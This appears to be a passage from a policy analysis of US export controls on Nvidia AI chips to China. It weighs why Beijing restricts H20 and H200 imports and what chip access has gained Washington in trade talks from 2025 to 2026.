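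The economist Albert Hirschman explained this kind of danger in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). A country gains power over a trading partner from its ability to stop the trade, and that power is greater when the partner benefits more and would find it harder to trade with someone else. By 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria bought only about 1 per cent of Germany's, so an interruption would have hurt Bulgaria far more. Hirschman added that such trade creates groups inside the weaker country whose income depends on good relations with the stronger one, and who press their government to maintain those relations. Chinese internet companies that rely on Nvidia could become such a group.

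Hirschman also described a "supply effect", in which a state uses trade to stockpile goods and shifts its purchases to reliable partners. In an essay on interest.co.nz, the economic historian Barry Eichengreen gives self-sufficiency in semiconductors as a modern example. In *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman later criticised his own book for treating dependence as too stable. The weaker country constantly focuses on the relationship while the stronger one is busy elsewhere, so the weaker country may work harder to escape its dependence than the stronger one works to preserve it. This describes China's chip policy fairly well, as it has outlasted several changes in American policy.

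Hirschman wrote mostly about trade between pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, study networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut an adversary out (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main financial example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. The US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds after 2001, and in 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect sanctioned Iranian banks. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network "to gain a bargaining advantage over others".

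Nvidia resembles a hub because so much AI software runs on CUDA. American export licences are a chokepoint, and location checks and lists of remote customers let Washington monitor who uses the chips. The network theory also explains why buying from AMD would not solve China's problem. The same American rules cover AMD's chips and the factories that make them. China needs its own network, including memory, chipmaking machines and software, and the self-reliance policy is roughly an attempt to build one.

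Chinese experts expect Washington to keep tightening chip controls. Several told Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, that American officials were using the scandal around Jensen Huang as a pretext for controls they already wanted (*US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*, 2026). The November rule on foreign data centres gave them fresh evidence. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site meant to serve ByteDance, and that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the loss of computing power "sets everyone back in China". Tan Kong Yam, a Singaporean economist, told them that China had learned it could not depend on the goodwill of American business leaders.

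But fear of a cut-off doesn't by itself explain why Beijing refused chips. A buyer who expects to lose a supplier should stock up, and Chinese companies did that with foreign high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines before the controls tightened. If Beijing had let in several hundred thousand H200s in the spring, its companies would have been better prepared for the November rule.

Stockpiling Nvidia chips does not end dependence on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. The more programs Chinese companies write for CUDA, the more they will need Nvidia's next chip after the stock wears out. Foreign memory and chipmaking machines help Chinese factories make chips, whereas a finished H200 gives developers a reason not to use Chinese ones. This version of the dependence argument is close to the protection argument, since Beijing considers protecting Huawei worth the drawbacks because it would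 make China need Washington less.

### Holding out for a better offer

Refusing a chip might also be a way to get a better one. In July 2025, according to Quartz, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States wanted to "keep one step ahead of what they can build" so that the Chinese would keep buying. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, an analysis written after Washington let H20 sales resume, calls this a "sliding scale", in which Washington permits sales of stronger Nvidia chips as Huawei improves. The Biden administration had instead tried to "freeze" the performance limit and let China fall further behind.

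Under a sliding scale, Beijing benefits from promoting Huawei, as Rhodium Group points out, because better Chinese chips would push Washington to relax the limit further. Suppose Washington always offers a chip 20 per cent faster than Huawei's best. If Huawei's best chip rises from 50 units of speed to 80, the American chip on offer rises from 60 to 96. Beijing's investment in Huawei then lets Chinese companies choose between a better Huawei chip and a better American one.

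This tactic seemed to work in 2025. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 in August, and in December Trump offered the much more powerful H200. But Nvidia lobbied hard for sales throughout, so it is unclear how much Beijing's refusal contributed. Beijing may also want something other than a better chip, since it has pressed Washington to relax limits on high-bandwidth memory.

Beijing does not seem to be refusing the H200s to get a better deal. Negotiators who are holding out normally tell the other side what they want, but Beijing has apparently never said in public what it would take for the H200s to enter. Chinese diplomats could do that in private, although the restrictions themselves are no secret. ChinaTechNews' *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) quotes an Nvidia spokesperson complaining of "China's own limits on US imports". Beijing has also signalled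 approval of the much slower RTX Pro 5500, which a buyer holding out for a better chip would be unlikely to accept.

This can still fit the bargaining theory. The card was designed to comply with US limits, so Beijing can let its companies buy it without appearing to accept a favour from Washington. An H200, by contrast, needs a US licence and gives the US Treasury a 25 per cent cut, so buying it in bulk would show Washington that its concession was valuable.

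### The "addicted" remark

Lutnick's comments to CNBC on 15 July 2025 offended people in Beijing. The day after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, he said that the United States was not selling China its best chips, or even its third best, but the "fourth one down". He said the aim was to sell China "enough that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack". Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* quotes him at length.

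In China, talk of addiction can recall the first Opium War, which Britain fought from 1839 to 1842 after Chinese officials tried to stamp out the opium trade. Chinese schools teach the defeat as the start of a century of humiliation. According to the newsletter Arpu, the Financial Times reported that some senior Chinese leaders found Lutnick's comments "insulting" and that officials then looked for ways to restrict the chip purchases. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia sixteen days after the interview.

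The timing makes it plausible that the remark had some effect, but China had already been trying to replace foreign chips for years. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* reports that the remark intensified this effort. Rhodium Group notes that energy-efficiency rules from the planning commission (NDRC) had technically barred new H20 installations since 2024, even if nobody enforced them.

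A second insulting remark by Lutnick did not lead to a refusal. On 1 September 2026, between meetings with Chinese and Turkish officials, he compared American AI to a teacher and China's open-weight models to a student who "can't be in the lead", according to Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* (2026). Within four weeks, the industry ministry had told some companies that it intended to approve purchases of the RTX Pro 5500. Chinese leaders may have minded this remark less than the first, or needed the chips more.

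The first remark also gave Chinese officials a reason to buy fewer chips, even if they took no offence. In it, the cabinet member in charge of export controls said that Washington was selling chips to keep China dependent.

### Divided government and security

Some analysts doubt that Beijing's refusals reflect a single decision. In the 1980s the American political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg argued that Chinese economic policy often emerged from bargaining among ministries, each protecting its own responsibilities. Events since 2025 are at least consistent with that argument. The CAC told companies to cancel one workstation card, the industry ministry welcomed a similar one a year later, and the NDRC approved H200 purchases in January 2026 before settling the conditions.

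In July 2025, the Ministry of State Security, which runs civilian intelligence, publicly warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors. But according to the New York Times, as relayed by EconoTimes, the ministry had for at least two years been helping Chinese companies obtain and smuggle advanced chips, through a unit that reported directly to the minister. Chinese customs officers were meanwhile inspecting ports for smuggled chips, so if the report is right, two parts of the state were working against each other.

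Disagreement is hard to disprove as an explanation because it can account for almost any reversal. But it implies that policy should have no steady direction, and one part of this policy has been steady. By August 2025 there was already a push in Beijing to bar foreign chips from inference once Chinese production improved, according to TweakTown's *China pushing to ban foreign chips from being used for AI inference*. Eleven months later, officials attached much the same preference to the H200 quota. Disagreement therefore seems to explain the delays and sudden reversals better than it explains the policy's direction.

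Security concerns play a smaller role. They explain the strict policy on government work and the ban on processing sensitive data with H200s well, but not why Beijing became more willing to accept a workstation card from a supplier it had accused of hiding backdoors, unless officials had privately resolved their doubts.

### Which explanation fits Beijing's conduct?

| What Beijing did | Explanations that predict it | Explanations it counts against |
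|---|---|---|
| Approved small numbers of H200s, case by case | Protection, dependence, bargaining and security about equally | None |
| Allowed H200s for training and preferred Chinese chips for inference | Protection; security in part | Dependence, weakly |
| Welcomed the RTX Pro 5500 | Protection, but only if shortages change the policy; bargaining in part | Insult, security |
| Directed H200s to Hong Kong | Protection, bargaining and divided government about equally | Security |
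| Tolerated renting abroad | Protection | Dependence, security |

Beijing's approval of only small numbers of H200s is weak evidence of its motive, since almost any government with doubts about a product might ration it. The application process is slightly stronger evidence, because companies had to justify choosing Nvidia over a Chinese supplier, according to Feng. That requirement suggests Beijing wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers.

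A wish to protect Chinese chipmakers would also explain why Beijing treats training and inference differently. Chinese chips can already do much of the inference, so Beijing reserves that market for them and allows Nvidia's chips for training, where Chinese chips cannot yet compete. Security concerns partly support the same policy, but a government that feared a cut-off above all might have done the reverse, because losing access to new chips would harm the training of advanced models more than services already running.

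The RTX Pro 5500 is the hardest fact to reconcile with the theory that Beijing refuses chips to protect Chinese chipmakers. Liu reports in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* that companies wanted the card because they were struggling to run their chatbots and agents. Running these products is inference, the market Beijing had been saving for Huawei. The approval makes sense if Beijing relaxes protection when domestic supply cannot meet demand, and Huawei admitted that same month that it could not keep up with orders. The industry ministry's involvement also fits the theory. The ministry is responsible for promoting Chinese chipmakers, so if it was willing to let the cards in, it had probably concluded that they would do Huawei little harm.

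By that reasoning Beijing should have admitted more H200s too, since training chips were even scarcer. Two differences between the chips may explain why it did not. The workstation card lacks the fast links needed for large training systems, so it does not threaten the Ascend 950DT, which Huawei was about to release for that purpose. The H200 also needs an American licence, and Washington could present its entry as a concession. The public record doesn't show whether protecting Huawei or bargaining with Washington mattered more to Beijing.

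Directing the H200s to Hong Kong fits several explanations. It keeps the chips out of the mainland market, lets Beijing release them later in exchange for a concession, and gives both sides of an internal dispute part of what they want. It fits the security explanation badly, because Chinese law treats sending personal data from the mainland to Hong Kong as a cross-border transfer. If Nvidia still owns the chips, they would also be a poor reserve against an American cut-off, because Nvidia could sell them elsewhere.

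Beijing's tolerance of renting chips abroad may reveal the most about its motives. Washington can cut off rented chips more easily than any others, and Chinese companies have to send their data out of the country to use them. A government driven mainly by fear of dependence or spying would have discouraged renting first. Instead, on 17 November 2026, the day after Washington restricted the practice, Beijing condemned the new rule as economic coercion and threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes. Smith concludes that Beijing was defending a route on which its own policy depended. Renting let companies train models on Nvidia's best chips while Huawei kept more of the mainland market, though it also kept those companies' programmers on CUDA.

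### Do sales keep China dependent?

Others make Lutnick's blunt argument more carefully. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that denying China American chips pushes it to develop its own, and that sales help keep the United States ahead. The period before October 2022 supports this. Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips freely, and Nvidia had 95 per cent of the market by its own account. The companies chose the better product and wrote their software for it. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have since ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s. These orders suggest that they would choose Nvidia again.

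But the argument assumes that Chinese companies decide how many chips to buy. Rhodium Group thinks the strategy was arguably viable until the 2022 controls, after which Beijing came to see self-reliance as a matter of national survival and became far more willing to intervene.

Beijing can defeat the strategy by rationing imports. Suppose Chinese companies need 100 units of computing power and Chinese chipmakers can supply 40. If the companies were free to choose, they might buy 90 units from Nvidia and 10 from Huawei, which would struggle to pay for its next chip. Beijing can instead set an import quota of 60. The companies still get all the computing power they need, and Huawei sells everything it makes. When Chinese output rises to 70, Beijing cuts the quota to 30. American sales would have helped China through the shortage without making it dependent.

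Companies can also use Nvidia's chips while preparing to switch to Chinese ones. Rhodium Group compares this with HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system for phones. Early versions could run apps written for Google's Android, which gave developers time to write new ones. In 2024 Huawei launched a version that no longer needed Android. Huawei was reportedly working on similar software to run CUDA programs on its Ascend chips, though that is technically much harder.

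Beijing has been stricter than the quota in the example. It let in only tens of thousands of H200s when the shortage was at least ten times larger, so it gave up computing power to limit its dependence. China still relies on American chips, and developers who use them still write for CUDA. These chips supply about two-thirds of the AI computing power available to China, according to an Institute for Progress estimate reported by EconoTimes: 18 per cent from legal purchases, 22 per cent from smuggling and 23 per cent from renting abroad.

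The American argument is therefore right that Chinese companies would buy Nvidia's chips, but probably wrong about how freely Beijing will let them. A December commentary in Fortune (2025) argues that the controls made AI chips a matter of national pride in China, and that American companies probably wouldn't regain their market share even if Washington lifted the controls. A better test may come when Huawei has chips to spare. If Beijing then cuts Nvidia's quota, American sales will have supplied China while it worked toward self-reliance. If Beijing lets companies keep buying Nvidia's chips while Huawei's Ascend chips go unsold, Lutnick's strategy will have worked.

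## What has chip access bought Washington in talks with Beijing so far?

Washington has little to show for letting China buy Nvidia's H20 and H200. No public document records a Chinese concession in return for either chip. American officials have both claimed and denied that they traded the H20 for rare-earth magnets, and Beijing says Washington approved H20 sales on its own initiative. The exchanges that both governments acknowledge involved other things, including chip-design software and a rule on blacklisted companies.

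### Rare earths as counter-leverage

Rare earths are 17 metals that are hard to separate because their chemistry is similar. China refines most of the world's supply and makes about 90 per cent of the strong magnets that contain them. Those magnets are used in car motors, missiles and fighter jets. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets made with them. Shipments collapsed, and in May Ford shut a Chicago factory for a week because it was short of magnets.

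Fortune (2025) describes China as adopting the American tactic of export controls. China's controls work faster because a car factory without rare-earth magnets stops within weeks, while an AI laboratory that cannot buy new chips keeps using its old ones. Magnets are also a small business for China, so Beijing loses little money by withholding them. But according to CSIS's *London Calling*, using such leverage gives both countries more reason to become self-reliant, although in rare earths that may take longer than many governments would like.

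### London, June 2025

In Geneva in May 2025, both governments postponed large tariff increases. American officials expected Chinese magnets to start arriving again. When few did, Washington restricted sales of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane to China. Negotiators settled the dispute in London on 9 and 10 June. According to the Chinese commerce ministry, China would "review and approve eligible export applications for controlled items", and the United States would lift a series of restrictions in turn (Associated Press in Fortune, 2025).

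The H20, which Washington had restricted in April, was not part of that bargain as officials described it at the time. Bessent told a Senate subcommittee that month that Washington was not trading chips for rare earths, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). He said the administration had "done just the opposite" of easing China's access, citing the H20 restriction as proof.

Reuters reported that Chinese negotiators in London appeared to link the release of magnets for military use to American limits on the most advanced AI chips, according to The Annapurna Express' *US-China trade truce leaves military-use rare earth issue unresolved, sources say*. If the report is right, Beijing had identified the magnets as something it might trade for AI chips. Washington kept the limits, and the talks left the supply of military-use magnets unresolved.

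### The H20 decision of July 2025

Jensen Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July, and four days later Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025) records how officials explained the decision. Bessent, who had denied any exchange a month earlier, called the H20 restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". Asked whether there had been a quid pro quo, he said "it was all part of a mosaic". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, called the decision part of "the overall trade negotiation". Lutnick was the most direct, telling Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets" (Malay Mail, 2025).

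Beijing disputed the American claims on 18 July, when its commerce ministry told a reporter that Washington had acted on its own initiative, according to Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025). A fuller translation by GMT8 Press (2025) shows that the ministry treated the London bargain as a separate matter. China had approved export applications, and by early July, before Nvidia's announcement, the United States had cancelled the restrictions discussed in London.

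The American account then changed again. On 23 July Lutnick said that Washington had offered to lift the H20 controls in exchange for looser limits on magnets, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). He also said Trump had decided that China could buy the chips "if things are going well". Less than a week later, during talks in Stockholm, Bessent was asked about export controls and said "there's nothing that's being exchanged for anything". US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two days of talks had not covered American export controls. International Trade Today's *Another 90-Day Truce for China as Yet Undecided* (2025) quotes both men. When a reporter asked Greer for China's biggest concession, he said, "They blocked all of their rare earth magnets, and now we're getting them."

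All of these speakers had reasons to give a slanted account. American officials had to explain why a chip they had restricted on security grounds in April was acceptable in July, and a trade for magnets was a better explanation than a visit from a chief executive. Chinese officials would not want to owe anything for a chip that Lutnick had just described as a way to get their developers "addicted".

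The timing is better evidence than the statements. Chinese customs figures show that magnet exports to the United States rose from about 46 tonnes in May to 353 tonnes in June, before Washington promised to license the H20. Beijing may have delivered early because of a private promise, but that is less likely if, as the New York Times reported, Trump decided to lift the restriction by the end of an hour-long meeting with Huang. Two senior House Democrats, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, cite that report in a letter released by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025). It is most likely that Trump eased the rule after Nvidia lobbied him, when relations with Beijing made it convenient, and that his officials later described it as a trade.

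Even if this was a trade, Washington gave back access it had taken away three months earlier. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks argue that the administration acted discreditably, either by trading away a control that protected national security or by imposing one on an American company to gain leverage over tariffs. Under Secretary Kessler had testified on 12 June that BIS bases its controls on national security and foreign policy, which is hard to reconcile with Bessent's "negotiating chip" remark.

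Treating the H20 as negotiable may also have hurt Washington outside the talks. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, wrote that China had tried for more than 40 years to make American security controls part of trade bargaining and had "finally succeeded". He expected allies to wonder why they should restrict their own sales of chipmaking machines to China if Washington was ready to trade away its controls.

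Washington negotiated a price for the H20 with Nvidia, but there is no record of Trump bargaining with Beijing over the chip. Trump said he first asked for 20 per cent of the revenue and Huang talked him down to 15, according to Fortune (2025).

### Busan and the H200

Both governments added controls in the autumn of 2025. On 29 September BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any subsidiary in which they held at least half the shares, a change known as the affiliates rule. On 9 October China announced rare-earth controls that covered even foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff, but he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed a truce.

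The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) sets out the terms in two lists. China would:

- suspend the October rare-earth controls and issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals;
- end its investigations of American chip companies;
- buy at least 12 million tonnes of American soybeans by the end of the year, and 25 million in each of the next three years;
- act against the export of chemicals used to make the drug fentanyl.

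The United States would cut its fentanyl tariffs by ten percentage points and suspend the affiliates rule and a set of shipping measures for a year. Neither list mentions AI chips.

Before the meeting, Trump said he might discuss Nvidia's Blackwell chips with Xi. Afterwards he said they had talked about chips but not Blackwell, and that China would discuss its purchases with Nvidia. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Lutnick, Greer and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had advised him against offering Blackwell. If so, the officials who ran the trade talks helped exclude the chip most likely to interest Beijing.

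The H200 decision came less than six weeks later. In late November, Lutnick told Bloomberg that Trump was weighing Huang's wish to sell the chip against many others' objections. Lutnick did not mention a Chinese offer. Huang met Trump again on 3 December, and on 8 December Trump announced on social media that he would allow the sales. He wrote that he had informed Xi, who had "responded positively", but named no Chinese commitment.

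The H200 looks even more like a unilateral easing than the H20 does, because this time senior American officials did not claim to have received anything in return. Within a day of Trump's post, Chinese regulators were reportedly planning to limit the chip, which would be odd if Beijing had just made a concession to get it. However, a Reuters story in November 2026 described the H200 licences as an agreement between the two governments, and Trump could have made a private promise in Busan.

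### Beijing in May and Washington in September

By 11 May 2026, BIS had licensed nearly 880,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips for China. Trump arrived in Beijing that week. China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court had already struck down a central part of his tariffs. Washington therefore had more reason than before to ask for something in return for chips.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit mentions neither chips nor AI. It says China would buy 200 Boeing aircraft, buy at least $17 billion of farm products a year, and address American concerns about rare earth shortages. The two governments also created a Board of Trade, but only for "non-sensitive goods", so it does not cover AI chips.

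Beijing's account of the aircraft deal shows how it presents an exchange it wants. Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), an NPR comparison of the two sides' announcements, reports that China described the Boeing purchase as part of a bargain in which Washington would guarantee enough jet engines and parts. The White House's announcement did not mention the engines. Beijing has never described a bargain of this kind over the H20 or H200.

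Rare earths were also back on the agenda. In November 2025 the White House had said that China's general licences would amount to the "de facto removal" of its controls. Six months later the White House was again reporting a Chinese promise to address shortages. Beijing maintained that its controls were lawful and that it reviewed applications for civilian use. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, called rare earths "the real test case" for the summit's results. As long as exporters need licences, Beijing can slow the supply without announcing it and offer to speed it up at the next meeting.

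Xi visited Washington on 24 and 25 September. The leaders agreed to open a channel on AI safety and keep working on tariff cuts for $30 billion of goods, and the White House said China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028 (Fortune, 2026, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House named the channel the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's preferred term for AI, and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two sides also agreed to discuss how to notify each other of AI incidents. Greer said the summit had brought "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

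Washington could hardly have used chip access to win Chinese restraint on AI in September, because Trump was not seeking any. Before the talks, he said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi used the visit to call for AI to stay "under human control", while Trump resisted limits.

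### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump met Xi in Shenzhen three days after the US government restricted the foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent American chips. Huang had resigned the week before. *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (The Business Times, 2026) calls him perhaps the strongest proponent in Washington of selling AI hardware to China. Critics of the sales in Congress were using the moment to press for tighter controls. According to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026), American officials told CNBC that Trump did not plan to raise Nvidia with Xi and that the talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement.

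Two American television interviews are the main sources for what the leaders agreed on AI. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

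Bessent was more specific on CNBC the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much narrower, because a drone that chose its own target in an operation a general had ordered would break the first rule but not the second. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

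Chip access seems to have had no part in this. Washington had just tightened its rules, and Bessent said the H200 remained the best chip China could buy because Trump had taken "a very firm line". He also said the military understanding was unrelated to the two countries' competition over AI. Similarly, in November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Biden restricted high-bandwidth memory a few weeks later. China has now accepted this kind of principle twice without getting better chips in return, and the principle is close to what Xi had been publicly asking for.

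The summit produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. BigGo Finance says the leaders agreed to maintain the truce, while the Reuters story says its future was left to their next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

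| Round | What Washington did on chips | What Beijing gave | Did they call it an exchange? |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 2025 | Lifted limits on chip-design software; kept those on AI chips | Licences for rare-earth exports | Yes, but not for AI chips |
| H20 decision, July 2025 | Promised H20 licences | Nothing new that anyone has identified | US officials said both yes and no; Beijing said no |
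| Busan, October 2025 | Suspended the affiliates rule | Rare earths, soybeans, an end to chip investigations | Yes, but not for AI chips |
| H200 decision, December 2025 | Allowed H200 sales | Nothing announced | Not at the time |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing announced | Aircraft and farm purchases, a promise on rare earths | Beijing did, for aircraft and engines |
| Washington, September 2026 | Nothing announced | Coal purchases, an AI dialogue | Not for chips |
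| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Tightened its rules three days earlier | A general understanding on military AI | No |

### What Beijing has asked for

China's best-documented request on chips is for high-bandwidth memory. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had told experts in the United States that they wanted Washington to relax its limits on the memory. One person told the newspaper that Vice-Premier He Lifeng's team had raised it in some of the three rounds of talks held by then, according to Republic World's *China Seeks US AI-Chip Export Control Relaxation Amid Trade Deal Negotiations*. The same month, Chinese officials were telling companies not to buy the H20, which comes with that memory attached, so Beijing evidently wanted the memory for Chinese chips.

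Beijing's public complaints have also been about Chinese companies. In its July 2025 response to the H20 approval, China's commerce ministry objected to American measures against Huawei's Ascend chips, as MLex's *China urges US to remove remaining trade restrictions after Nvidia chip approval* (2025) reports. BIS had warned that May that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world might breach American export rules. The ministry called on Washington to "continue to cancel" its restrictions on China in general, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Calls on US to 'Continue' Reversing Export Controls After H20s* (2025), and did not ask for a better Nvidia chip.

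Beijing got part of what it wanted on blacklisted companies when Washington suspended the affiliates rule. The parent companies stayed on the blacklist, but their subsidiaries could buy American goods again. Beijing has also protested for years against American, Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking equipment, but the main press accounts of the 2025 talks do not describe a specific request about them.

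The main exception to this pattern is the reported link in London between military-use magnets and the most advanced AI chips. Shen Dingli, a Shanghai scholar of international relations, also told NPR that Beijing wanted semiconductors, jet engines and a change in American policy on Taiwan out of the May 2026 summit, but he did not say which semiconductors. No public account describes Chinese negotiators asking for the H20 or H200 by name.

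### Did Beijing not want the chips, or did Washington not charge for them?

Beijing's response to the H200 is the best evidence that it placed little value on what Washington offered. It could have had hundreds of thousands of the chips without making any concession, but it let in only tens of thousands, so it probably would not have given up much to get them. Bessent described the result after Shenzhen as "a paucity of orders from the Chinese", although Chinese companies had sought far more chips than their government let in.

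Washington also reduced what it could get for chip access. In both July and December 2025, the approval became public before anyone had stated a condition, so Beijing had no reason to offer anything in return. In the London talks, by contrast, Washington withheld chip-design software until China approved rare-earth exports, and the exports recovered. Beijing had a strong reason to want the software back because Chinese chip designers depend on it. But Washington only regained a supply that China had sold freely until April.

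Beijing's reactions to new American restrictions also indicate what it values. Ten days after BIS published the affiliates rule, China announced its broadest rare-earth controls yet. When Washington restricted rented Nvidia chips in November 2026, Beijing threatened countermeasures, but Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport two days later. The comparison is imperfect because by then China was hosting a regional summit and had a truce to protect, but it suggests that Beijing cares more about its blacklisted companies than about access to Nvidia's hardware.

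Chip sales might still have helped calm relations, a benefit that wouldn't appear in a fact sheet. Ray Wang, a semiconductor analyst at the Futurum Group, told Fortune in 2025 that Washington had signalled that the H20 licences were part of its trade truce with Beijing, and Lutnick's remark about things going well also suggests a link. But China had other reasons to keep the truce. Ryan Hass of Brookings, a former adviser to President Barack Obama, said before Shenzhen that Beijing wanted to prolong "this fragile stability" for as long as it could. The truce has also survived Beijing's refusal of most H200s and Washington's new restrictions, so it does not seem to depend on Nvidia's sales.

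Washington's failure to demand a concession probably matters more for the H20, which it approved before Beijing had shown that it would turn the chip away. Beijing's lack of interest explains more about the H200, because by December 2025 Chinese officials had spent four months discouraging purchases of Nvidia's weaker chips and would probably have refused such a demand. Neither case shows what Beijing would concede for Blackwell chips or high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese negotiators reportedly raised and Washington has not offered.

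## How much would relaxed controls be worth to Beijing in an AI agreement?

More licences for Nvidia's H200 would probably win Washington few concessions in an agreement to limit AI, because Beijing already lets in far fewer of the chips than Washington has licensed. Beijing would probably concede more for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), chipmaking tools or Nvidia's newest chips. But those would also do the most to help China catch up with the United States, and Beijing would have good reason to doubt that Washington would keep supplying them.

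### A simple model

To the Chinese government, an imported chip is worth the computing it adds over the best alternative, minus the price, the harm to Chinese chipmakers and the expected damage if Washington later cuts off the supply. Companies count the computing and the price but mostly ignore the harm to chipmakers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first imported chip is worth $60,000 to China and each further chip is worth 10 cents less, because companies put the first chips to their most valuable uses. Each chip costs $30,000 and does another $10,000 of harm to the country by prolonging its dependence on Nvidia. Assume for now that nobody expects a cut-off.

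- Companies would keep buying until one more chip was worth only its price. That happens at 300,000 chips, because 60,000 − 0.10 × 300,000 = 30,000.
- The government also counts the $10,000 of harm, so it stops when one more chip is worth $40,000. It admits 200,000.
- The first chip leaves China $20,000 better off and the last leaves it no better off. The average gain is $10,000 a chip, or $2 billion in total.

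If Washington licenses 900,000 chips instead of 200,000, Beijing still admits 200,000 and gains $2 billion, so it has no reason to concede anything for the extra licences. But if the harm from dependence disappeared, Beijing would admit all 300,000 chips its companies want and gain $4.5 billion.

Other changes also matter more than the number of licences:

| Change from the starting point | Chips admitted | China's gain |
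|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | $2.0 billion |
| Washington licenses more chips | 200,000 | $2.0 billion |
| The harm from dependence disappears | 300,000 | $4.5 billion |
| Washington drops a 25 per cent tariff and the price falls to $24,000 | 260,000 | $3.4 billion |
| Fear of a cut-off adds $5,000 to the cost of each chip | 150,000 | $1.1 billion |
| Better Chinese chips make each import worth $10,000 less | 100,000 | $0.5 billion |

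The gain changes faster than the quota because a higher cost reduces both the number of chips and the benefit from each one. In the example, when Chinese chips improve, the quota halves but the gain falls by three-quarters.

### What an import quota reveals

A quota shows what the last chip is worth to the government, but little about what the others are worth. In the example, Beijing would pay nothing for chip number 200,001, but it would lose $2 billion if Washington stopped all sales. Another country might value its first chip at $100,000 and each further chip at 30 cents less than the one before. It would also stop at 200,000 chips but would gain $6 billion from them, so an outsider who knew only the quota could not tell the two countries apart.

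Beijing's reported plan to allow imports of fewer than 200,000 H200s is therefore good evidence that it would not make concessions for permission to buy more, but much weaker evidence that it would not mind a complete ban.

Prices give a rough idea of how much harm Beijing thinks one more chip would do. In October 2026 sellers in China were asking about $111,000 for an H200 with its share of the server, up from about $35,000 a year earlier. If companies would pay the higher price, and Beijing could have let in another chip at the lower one, then by keeping it out Beijing acted as if that chip would do China about $76,000 of harm, the difference between the two prices. The true figure is probably lower, because the high price comes from a small market and a memory shortage has also raised the price of legal chips. Beijing may also have been keeping chips out to gain something in talks, which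 the model leaves out.

The model also assumes that every chip does the same harm. But the first 10,000 H200s probably do Huawei almost no harm, while a million could lead whole companies to stay with CUDA. That would help explain why Beijing has admitted some H200s, but only a few.

### Comparing the possible offers

Washington could offer several things besides the H200. The ratings here are judgements based on how Beijing has behaved and what it has asked for.

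| Offer | Likely worth to Beijing | Fit with self-reliance | Ease of withdrawal | Security cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20-class chips | Low, but higher in a shortage | Fair; they compete with Huawei in inference | Easy for new sales; delivered chips keep working | Low |
| H200s | Low for more licences; moderate if the alternative is a ban | Poor | As for the H20 | Moderate |
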